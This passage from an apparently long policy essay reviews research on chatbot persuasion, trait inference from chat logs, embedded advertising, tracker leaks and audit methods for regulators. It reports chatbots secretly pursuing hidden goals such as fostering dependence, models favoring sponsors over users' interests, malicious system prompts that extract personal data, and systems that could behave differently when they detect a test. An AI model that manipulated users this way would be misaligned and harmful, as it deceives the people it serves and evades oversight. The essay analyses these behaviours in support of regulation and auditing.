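A chatbot's own personality seems to have little effect on people's decisions. In *The Bots of Persuasion*, Genç, Niforatos and colleagues (2026) gave each of 360 people one of eight chatbots that asked for donations. Each chatbot had a different mix of optimism, authority and emotion, and none was matched to the user. The mix changed how people felt about the chatbot but did not change overall whether they donated, although pessimistic chatbots tended to raise more money.

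| Experiment | People | Model | What the tailored version used | Result of tailoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and Margetts | 8,587 | GPT-4 | Demographics and politics | No detectable gain: 4.83 points, against 6.20 without |
| Salvi and colleagues | 900 | GPT-4 | Demographics and politics | A clear lead over human debaters only with tailoring |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | 76,977 | 19 models, up to GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 | Starting opinion, demographics and politics | 0.43 points more |
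| Rahman and colleagues, style | 240 | GPT-5.4 | Big Five scores | No reliable change |
| Rahman and colleagues, context | The same 240 | GPT-5.4 | Values and circumstances | 59.2% changed their ranking, against 35.0% without |
| Yazan and colleagues | 407 | GPT-5.4 | Job, studies and hobbies | Less persuasive, unless the chatbot was also warm |

### When the chatbot has to work out the trait itself

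In all the experiments in the table, participants described themselves in a questionnaire, and the researchers gave that information to the chatbot. A company that infers traits during a conversation will sometimes guess wrong, so the gains above may overstate what it could achieve with the same kind of trait.

The experiments could also understate the importance of live inference, because the untailored chatbots in the conversations still read everything people typed to them. In the study of investments, even the untailored version received each participant's first ranking and the reasons for it. These experiments measured how much a stored profile adds to a chatbot that is already responding to the person, but none measured how much the responding itself adds to persuasion.

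The closest evidence comes from comparing conversations with written messages. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation with GPT-4o or GPT-4.5 moved opinion by about 10 points, while a 200-word message from the same model moved it by about 7. Some of that 3-point gap may come from the model inferring what sort of person it is talking to. But a nine-minute conversation also contains more facts than a short message, takes more of the person's attention, and lets the model answer their actual objections. Nobody knows how much each of these contributes to the gap.

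An experiment could test whether inferring traits during a conversation makes a chatbot more persuasive by using a second piece of software to remove clues to those traits from users' messages. The woman choosing between two spreadsheet courses might type that the beginners' course is probably safer, because everyone on her team learned this ages ago. In one group, the chatbot would receive her words. In the other, it would receive only "Is the beginners' course a good choice?" If the chatbot persuaded both groups equally, inferring traits during the conversation would add nothing. None of these studies ran such an experiment. They also didn't compare a chatbot that adapts to a passing state, such as fear or exhaustion, with one that doesn't, although lawmakers worry most about that kind of tailoring.

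*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem et al., 2026) provides indirect evidence. In the study, 1,035 people asked GPT-4o for everyday advice about things like loneliness or investing, while some versions of the chatbot secretly pursued another goal, such as making the person more dependent on it. Four language models then read the transcripts and predicted how far each person's belief had moved. GPT-4o's predictions had a correlation of 0.46 with the real changes, accounting for about a fifth of the variation. When it was also given the person's demographics and Big Five scores, the correlation was 0.45. Of the four models, only DeepSeek's predicted clearly better with the profile. If these traits don't help a model predict whose beliefs will change, they are unlikely to help that model much in changing them.

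Benchmarks in which the chatbot has to discover the trait give more alarming results, but the people in them are simulated. In *Ψ-Bench* (Han, Du and colleagues, 2026), ten models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, tried to persuade characters without being told their personalities. When the researchers revealed the profiles, the models' persuasion scores rose by 18% on average, while wrong profiles made little difference. Software the researchers trained to infer the profile from the conversation also improved the scores.

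Another language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, played the characters from written profiles and also judged how far they had been persuaded. A persuader that has the profile therefore has some of the instructions the other model is following. Real people are much less consistent than these characters. Five human participants held 50 conversations, and the scores for persuading them correlated at about 0.45 with the scores for persuading their simulated counterparts. So the benchmark is a reasonable way to compare models, but a poor way to estimate how much a profile would help persuade real people.

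The system that most resembles psychographic targeting by live inference has the same weakness, because it was tested on simulated people. In *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation*, Zeng, Legaspi and Ikeda (2026) built an agent that asks for donations to a children's charity. After each exchange, it re-estimates the donor's personality, stored as a list of 81 numbers, and uses the estimate to choose among 27 tactics, such as praising the donor or citing the charity's record. The designers rewarded it for agreement and larger donations, and penalised it when donors changed their minds. It earned more reward with the personality estimate than without it. Because a small language model simulated the donors, the result shows that a company could build such a system and train it cheaply, but doesn't show that it would raise more money from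 people.

### Advertisements inside the answer

Tailoring can also help a company by making an advertisement hard to recognise. In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) built a chatbot that, like the one in case 3, put a sponsor's message inside its answers. It ran on GPT-4o or GPT-3.5, both now superseded. It inferred each user's interests, demographics and personality from the conversation, picked a product related to the subject, and worked it into the reply. The 179 participants, who believed they were testing the chatbot's personality, got either no advertisements, unlabelled ones, or ones with a small blue "Sponsored" link in the corner of the reply.

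Depending on the group, 67% to 88% of participants shown advertisements noticed products or brands in the answers, but fewer realised that these were advertisements. One said it seemed the chatbot "was just giving suggestions". About half of those shown the "Sponsored" link didn't notice it, and hardly anyone clicked on it. Participants rated answers with unlabelled advertisements as more credible and helpful than answers without advertisements. When they learned about the advertising, many called it manipulative and intrusive. Several who wanted the advertisements to stop asked the chatbot to stop them, so the controls may work better in the chat than behind a link.

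The experiment had no group with untailored advertisements, so it can't show that the inferred profile made anyone more likely to buy. The researchers also put an advertisement into every answer where the product was even remotely relevant, which few companies would do. The experiment does show that a small label in the corner fails with many users when the sponsor's message is in the chatbot's own voice. A label on a separate box below the answer, as in ChatGPT, may work better.

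A chatbot can favor a sponsor without knowing its user's traits. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested language models in situations where the user's interests conflicted with the company's, and most models sided with the company in many of them. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended a sponsored product that cost almost twice as much as the alternative in 83% of tests. GPT-5.1 interrupted a purchase to bring up sponsored options in 94%. The tests measured what the models wrote, not whether anyone followed the advice, but a user who trusts the chatbot and never sees the cheaper product has little chance to resist the recommendation.

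### What the results mean for each kind of rule

A limit on input data stops a chatbot from using a voter's profile but still lets it talk with her. According to figures from Hackenburg and colleagues, losing the profile would reduce the chatbot's persuasive effect in politics by less than half a point out of about nine. Regulation 2024/900, the EU's law on political advertising, therefore protects voters from persuasion much less than its strict conditions suggest, though it still protects their privacy.

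Decisions about money may be different, since a person's circumstances are more relevant to them. But requiring consent often won't stop a chatbot from using those circumstances. Rahman and colleagues point out that since June 2026 ChatGPT users have been able to connect their financial accounts and save "financial memories" to get more personal answers. Users who do this have good reasons to, but they have also agreed to the use of the kind of data that made the researchers' chatbot more persuasive.

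A use limit also covers what a person reveals as she types, so it wouldn't rely on a stored profile being valuable. Its coverage depends on how it defines traits. The People-First bill limits the use of a user's "personality or behavioral characteristics", but matching personality had no effect in the investment study, and the facts that may have made the difference, such as income and household, are neither personality nor behaviour. A rule limited to inferences about traits and emotional states has the same gap, because it wouldn't cover income that a user states herself. Utah's clause on mental health chatbots avoids this gap by covering anything the user types, but it applies only to advertisements.

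A better rule might distinguish tailoring the advice from tailoring the argument. A good financial adviser uses a client's income to decide which investment to recommend. The chatbot in the experiment had its recommendation fixed in advance and used the client's income to sell it. A use limit could let a chatbot use personal facts to choose a recommendation, but forbid using them to promote a recommendation chosen without them. That limit would not restrict tutors and doctors' assistants, and it would apply in case 4, where nobody is paying.

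The evidence so far suggests that chatbots get most of their influence from persuading everyone in the same way, and only conduct rules apply to that kind of persuasion. But the most effective method in the political experiments was to supply many factual claims, and lawmakers would not want to call that manipulation. When the claims are false, rules against deception fit the problem better than rules against exploiting weaknesses. However, American deception law covers commerce, so it could apply to a chatbot that sells insurance with false statistics but not to one that uses them to win votes.

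A rule that requires proof of an effect will also be hard to enforce from transcripts alone. Shen and colleagues ran four existing methods for detecting manipulation or judging persuasion on their 1,035 conversations and compared the scores with how far people's beliefs had moved. Nearly all the scores were useless as predictors, and the best had a correlation of only 0.14. The amount of manipulative language in a conversation can be a poor guide to how much it changes someone's mind. Transcripts would therefore be weak evidence that a chatbot had changed a person's decision, as the AI Act's ban on manipulative techniques requires, and an authority would depend on the company's own experiments. Washington's rule for children does not require proof of an effect.

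## Can anyone check what a chatbot infers and does with it?

If nobody can check whether companies follow a rule, only those that would have behaved that way anyway will follow it. When an insurer's chatbot presses a worried man to buy a policy, the insurer can learn from its own experiments whether the pressure worked. An investigator has at most a transcript, but must determine what the chatbot inferred about the man and whether that changed what it said next. It is easier to measure where his words were sent afterwards.

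### What models infer from ordinary text

The best-known early evidence concerns personal facts rather than personality. Staab, Vero and colleagues (*Beyond Memorization*, 2023) gave nine language models, all now obsolete, the public comments of 520 Reddit users and asked for eight attributes, including income, location and relationship status. The best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time. GPT-4 inferred that one user lived in Melbourne from a complaint about waiting to make a "hook turn" on the way to work. Software that strips personal details from text did not prevent such inferences, because it left in slang and context that the models used. The test somewhat favored the models, because the comments came from forums likely to contain such clues and the researchers' own readings of the profiles served as the correct answers.

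Chat logs are closer to what a chatbot company holds. For *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) collected complete ChatGPT histories donated by 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, who also answered a survey about themselves. A language model, Llama 3.3, removed the messages in which people stated their age, gender, religion or similar facts, then tried to infer three attributes from the remaining messages. The scores below run from 0 to 1 and combine how often a guess was right with how many of each group's members the model found.

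| Attribute | Llama 3.3 | Simpler software | Always guessing the largest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.86 | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| Gender | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| Age bracket | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.23 |

The first 5% of a person's messages was typically enough to infer their country and gender. Age was much harder, and the language model barely beat the simpler software. It didn't identify any of the 59 people aged 45 or over. Its mistakes followed stereotypes. It treated fluent English as a sign that someone was American and technical questions as a sign that someone was male, so it misclassified 165 of the 360 women as men. A system can choose an advertisement based on a wrong guess, so an auditor needs to know which guesses it acted on, whether or not they were true.

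Personality is harder to infer. *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions* (2024) tested GPT-4 in live chats. When the researchers told it to draw out people's traits, its estimates had an average correlation of 0.44 with their questionnaire scores, which accounts for about a fifth of the variation. In more natural chats the correlation was 0.22, or about a twentieth of the variation. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real World Conversations?* (2025) compared three models' readings of 555 real interviews with the speakers' descriptions of themselves and found a very weak match. The best model's correlation was 0.05 for whether a speaker was reserved.

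In the most relevant test, *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*, Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026) collected 62,090 real ChatGPT chats from 668 people and trained a small language model to sort each person into one of three groups on each Big Five trait. The model beat random guessing in several cases. In chats about relationships and personal reflection, its accuracy on extraversion was 44% higher than the baseline. If the baseline was a one-in-three guess, the model was right about 48% of the time. *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds* (Desmarais, 2026) reports that the best accuracy for any trait was 61%, and that the model struggled with conscientiousness and did better with longer histories.

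The model was tiny by current standards, so larger models could probably do better than 61%. Even 48% would be useful to an advertiser who sorts millions of people into groups and needs to be right only on average. It is much less useful to an investigator trying to prove that a company's software inferred that a particular woman was anxious.

### A trait that nobody wrote down

A ban on inferring traits would be hard to check by searching a company's systems for labels such as "anxious". A chatbot can adapt to a user's worry without ever labelling it, so an inspector could easily find nothing.

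Researchers can still look for the trait inside the model. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, studied a version of Meta's Llama 2. As this model reads a conversation, it turns the text into long lists of numbers, 5,120 to a list. The team trained formulas called probes to guess the user's age, gender, education or social class from such a list:

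p = σ(θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + … + θ₅₁₂₀x₅₁₂₀)

The x values are the model's internal numbers, the weights θ come from training, and σ turns the sum into a probability between 0 and 1. A campaign in the 2010s could use nearly the same weighted sum to predict neuroticism, with Facebook likes in place of the model's internal numbers.

The team had no real conversations labelled with the user's background, so they had GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 write 13,900 conversations with imaginary users. On conversations held back from training, the best probes identified the user's group correctly 94% to 98% of the time. To alter the model's picture of the user, the team trained a second set of probes and added a multiple of one probe's weights to the model's internal numbers while it was writing. This pushed the model towards treating the user as, for example, richer or older. When the team asked how to get to Hawaii,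 the chatbot at first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After they set the user to low social class, it said that no direct flights were available.

The researchers also displayed the probes' readings on a dashboard beside the chat, and 19 people tried it. After six turns, the readings for age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average, but were less accurate for women than for men. One man kept getting suggestions for dresses, and the dashboard showed that the model was treating him as a woman. An auditor would care more about whether the dashboard correctly showed the model's inference, as it did here, than whether that inference was true of the user.

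*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) has since undercut part of this evidence. It replaced the probes with software that uses no language model and looks only at which words and runs of letters appear in the same conversations. This software did nearly as well as the probes. It was right 91% to 98% of the time using only the imaginary users' own lines, so the clues were already in the wording. The probes' accuracy therefore can't establish that the model forms a picture of its user, though it doesn't show that the model lacks one. The Hawaii result is harder to dismiss, because changing the internal numbers did change the answer. But it shows how the model responds when those numbers are changed from outside, and an ordinary conversation may not change them that way.

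*User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) covers more models and traits than earlier work, studying 13 user attributes in three open models, Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and OLMo 3. It compresses each model's internal numbers into a shorter "user vector" and finds that probes can read the attributes from this vector almost as well as from the full set. To change how the model represents a user, the researchers calculate the difference between the average vectors of two groups of users and add it to the model's internal numbers. They compare the effect with that of a random change. If the method works in the much larger models that companies sell, an inspector would at least know where in a model to look for its inferences about users.

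### Watching what leaves the chatbot

Researchers can do the simplest check without the company's help. They open the chatbot in a browser that records every request the page sends, chat with it, and search the requests for anything that came from the conversation. Repeating this with cookies accepted and refused, and with free and paid accounts, shows which of these choices change what the page sends.

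In May 2026 IMDEA Networks, a research institute in Madrid, announced the results of tests on ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Perplexity. According to its *Your conversations with AI may not be as private as you think* (2026), all four used trackers from companies such as Meta, Google and TikTok. Grok and Perplexity sent trackers links to conversations, which were so weakly protected that anyone who had a link might be able to read the chat. The researchers had no evidence that any tracker company had done so.

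*6 of 9 AI chatbots pass chat titles or links to trackers* (Rijo, 2026) describes the findings of a later paper from the institute, which covers nine services. Every service contacted at least one advertising or tracking company. Six of the nine websites and three of the eight Android apps passed on conversation links, titles, prompts or screenshots, often with an identifier for the user. Refusing non-essential cookies left 80.8% of the outside services active. The researchers worked from Spain, used prompts about health, and ran each set-up once because trial runs had given identical results. Spain's data protection authority has asked for a review at EU level.

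*Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), a separate study of chatbot websites, found similar leaks, many of them unintentional. Ordinary tracking code collects the title of each page a person visits, and many chatbots title each conversation with a summary of it, so the tracker receives the summary. Many platforms also leaked the email address a user had registered with, which ties the summary to a person.

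Outside measurement gives good evidence of whether companies follow rules on sharing data, such as the GDPR's requirement of a legal ground or Utah's ban on selling or sharing what users of mental health chatbots type. It can also catch a company breaking a promise not to share chats. But it records only what leaves the user's browser or phone, so it would miss a transfer between the company's own servers. If Meta uses a chat to choose an Instagram advertisement, or OpenAI matches an advertisement to the current conversation, outsiders can't see that step.

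### Reading the records

An investigator with legal powers can ask for the company's internal records. One of the most useful is the system prompt, the instructions a chatbot receives before the user types anything. Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025), in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, got chatbots to draw more personal details out of people by changing only the system prompt. Anyone who read those prompts would have seen the intention at once. A prompt that tells the chatbot to stress refunds to nervous customers would be just as clear.

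Logs from the advertising system can settle a case under Utah's clause on advertisements, because they should show whether the software used the conversation. Training records are also worth requesting, because a company that rewarded its model for sales may never have written an instruction about nervous customers, and the system prompt would then show no sign of wrongdoing.

Auditors who read chat logs see users' private information, and Zaman and Garimella's results suggest that removing names and stated facts first would protect users only partly. They recommend controlled access and binding agreements against profiling the people in the data. Rules that make companies delete chats quickly also destroy the evidence auditors need, so a regulator might do better to require companies to keep a small random sample securely for a year or so.

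### Looking inside the model

Of these methods, only inspecting the model's internal numbers addresses the inference itself, but it is a poor way to enforce a ban on inference. If a probe shows that a model can tell worried users from calm ones, any attentive reader could do the same, and the result doesn't show that the company used the difference to sell anything.

An inspector could better test whether a chatbot acts on what it infers about a user by changing that inference inside the model. Suppose a chatbot recommends a sponsor's course more often to worried people. Engineers could push the model's internal estimate of the user's mood from "worried" towards "calm" without changing the conversation. If the extra recommendations disappeared, that would be fair evidence that the inferred worry was causing them. The technique is still unreliable, though. *Investigating Assistant Bias in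 LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) notes that such pushes can work unevenly across prompts or go too far. Outside researchers also can't try it on ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, because the companies keep the models' internals private.

### Paired users

An auditor can check compliance with a rule on use by directly testing whether the chatbot treats people differently because of a trait. For example, she could write 500 conversations in which someone asks for help choosing a spreadsheet course, then copy each one and change only the lines that reveal temperament. The user might write "Which of these should I take?" in one version and "I'll probably mess this up. Which of these is safer?" in the other. The auditor would then run every conversation from a new account and compare how often the chatbot recommends a sponsor's course in each version.

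Suppose it does so in 150 of the calm conversations (30%) and 180 of the worried ones (36%). The usual test divides the gap by the amount that chance would typically produce:

z = (0.36 − 0.30) / √(0.33 × 0.67 × (1/500 + 1/500)) = 0.06 / 0.0297 ≈ 2.0

The 0.33 is the rate for both groups together. The result is only just significant by the usual convention, which requires a z above 1.96. That threshold is used because a chatbot that treated both groups alike would produce a gap that large less than one time in 20.

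Smaller gaps take far more conversations to detect. If the rates were 30% and 32%, the auditor would need about 4,100 conversations per group to reach the same threshold. Even then, a real two-point difference would miss the threshold about half the time. To detect it four times in five, she would need about 8,400 per group. That is affordable because software can hold the conversations. A two-point gap is worth finding because, over a million conversations with worried users, it means 20,000 extra recommendations of the sponsor's product.

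She also has to decide in advance what she is looking for. If she tested all five Big Five traits at this threshold on a chatbot that ignored personality, she would have about a 23% chance of at least one false alarm.

A gap doesn't prove exploitation either, because a worried beginner has a good reason to prefer a course with refunds, and the sponsor's course may be the one that offers them. Running the same conversations with the sponsorship switched off would test this explanation, but it needs the company's cooperation. If worried users then got the course in 31% of conversations and calm users in 30%, the payment would explain most of the original gap. Showing that reliably takes more data, about 1,300 conversations in each of the four groups for the result to be just significant.

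The simulated users are the weak part of the method. An auditor can't just copy them from real logs, because nobody can reliably reconstruct an ordinary person's personality from a short chat about a task, according to Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) in *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations*. They had models play users and compared how each persona described itself with how it then behaved. The two matched well for well-known public figures and fictional characters, with correlations of 0.74 to 0.92, but this doesn't show that the personas resemble real people. Models that play users also tend to slip back into writing like an assistant, and a simulated nervous customer who writes that way shows few signs of nervousness.

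The opposite fault is also possible, because a chatbot could react to the style of the model that wrote the test conversations. In *How High Is 0.6?*, software that had learned to spot traits in conversations written by one model did worse on those written by another, at 76% to 90%, so part of what it had learned was the first model's style. An auditor could reduce this risk by using several models and some lines written by real people.

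Companies could also detect the test and make their chatbots behave differently during it. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to cut their emissions under test conditions, and regulators exposed this only in 2015, after the cars had passed official tests for years. Test accounts should therefore look ordinary, and an authority could check their results against a sample of real logs. No one seems to have published an audit that tests a live commercial chatbot using paired accounts with different personalities.

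| Method | Rules it can help enforce | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring data flows from outside | Limits on sharing data; promises about privacy | Anything that happens inside the company |
| Reading logs, prompts and training records | Utah's ban on using chats for advertisements; limits on stored profiles; Washington's list of manipulative techniques | Habits the model learned without an instruction |
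| Inspecting the model | In theory, a ban on inference | Whether the company gained from the inference |
| Paired simulated users | Use limits; bans on fitting advertisements to personality | Whether real people changed their decisions |

None of these methods can prove the hardest element of the AI Act's ban on manipulation, because a simulated user makes no decisions and suffers no harm.

### What regulators can demand now

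European authorities already have most of the legal powers they would need for these checks. Under the GDPR, a data protection authority can demand any personal data and information its work requires and get access to a company's premises and equipment. Under the DSA, the Commission can order the largest services to open their databases and algorithms and explain how they work. The AI Act lets the Commission evaluate general-purpose models itself and request access to their source code. National consumer authorities can buy goods and services under a false identity to test a trader, which is very close to a paired test. But European authorities lack practice, and staff who know how to run a probe or script 8,000 conversations.

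American agencies rely more on information they request from companies. The FTC can require documents and written answers, as it has from OpenAI, Anthropic and the makers of companion apps. State attorneys general have similar powers under consumer law. No federal agency seems to have a standing right to examine a chatbot's model or its advertising system. California's audits of companies that offer companion chatbots to minors will be the first regular inspections of this kind, and they may not begin until 2029.

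Outsiders can run paired tests, though a company's terms of service may forbid automated accounts. In 2020 a federal judge in Washington, D.C., held that researchers who create fake accounts to test websites for discrimination don't commit a federal computer crime merely by breaking the sites' terms. The company can still close the accounts.
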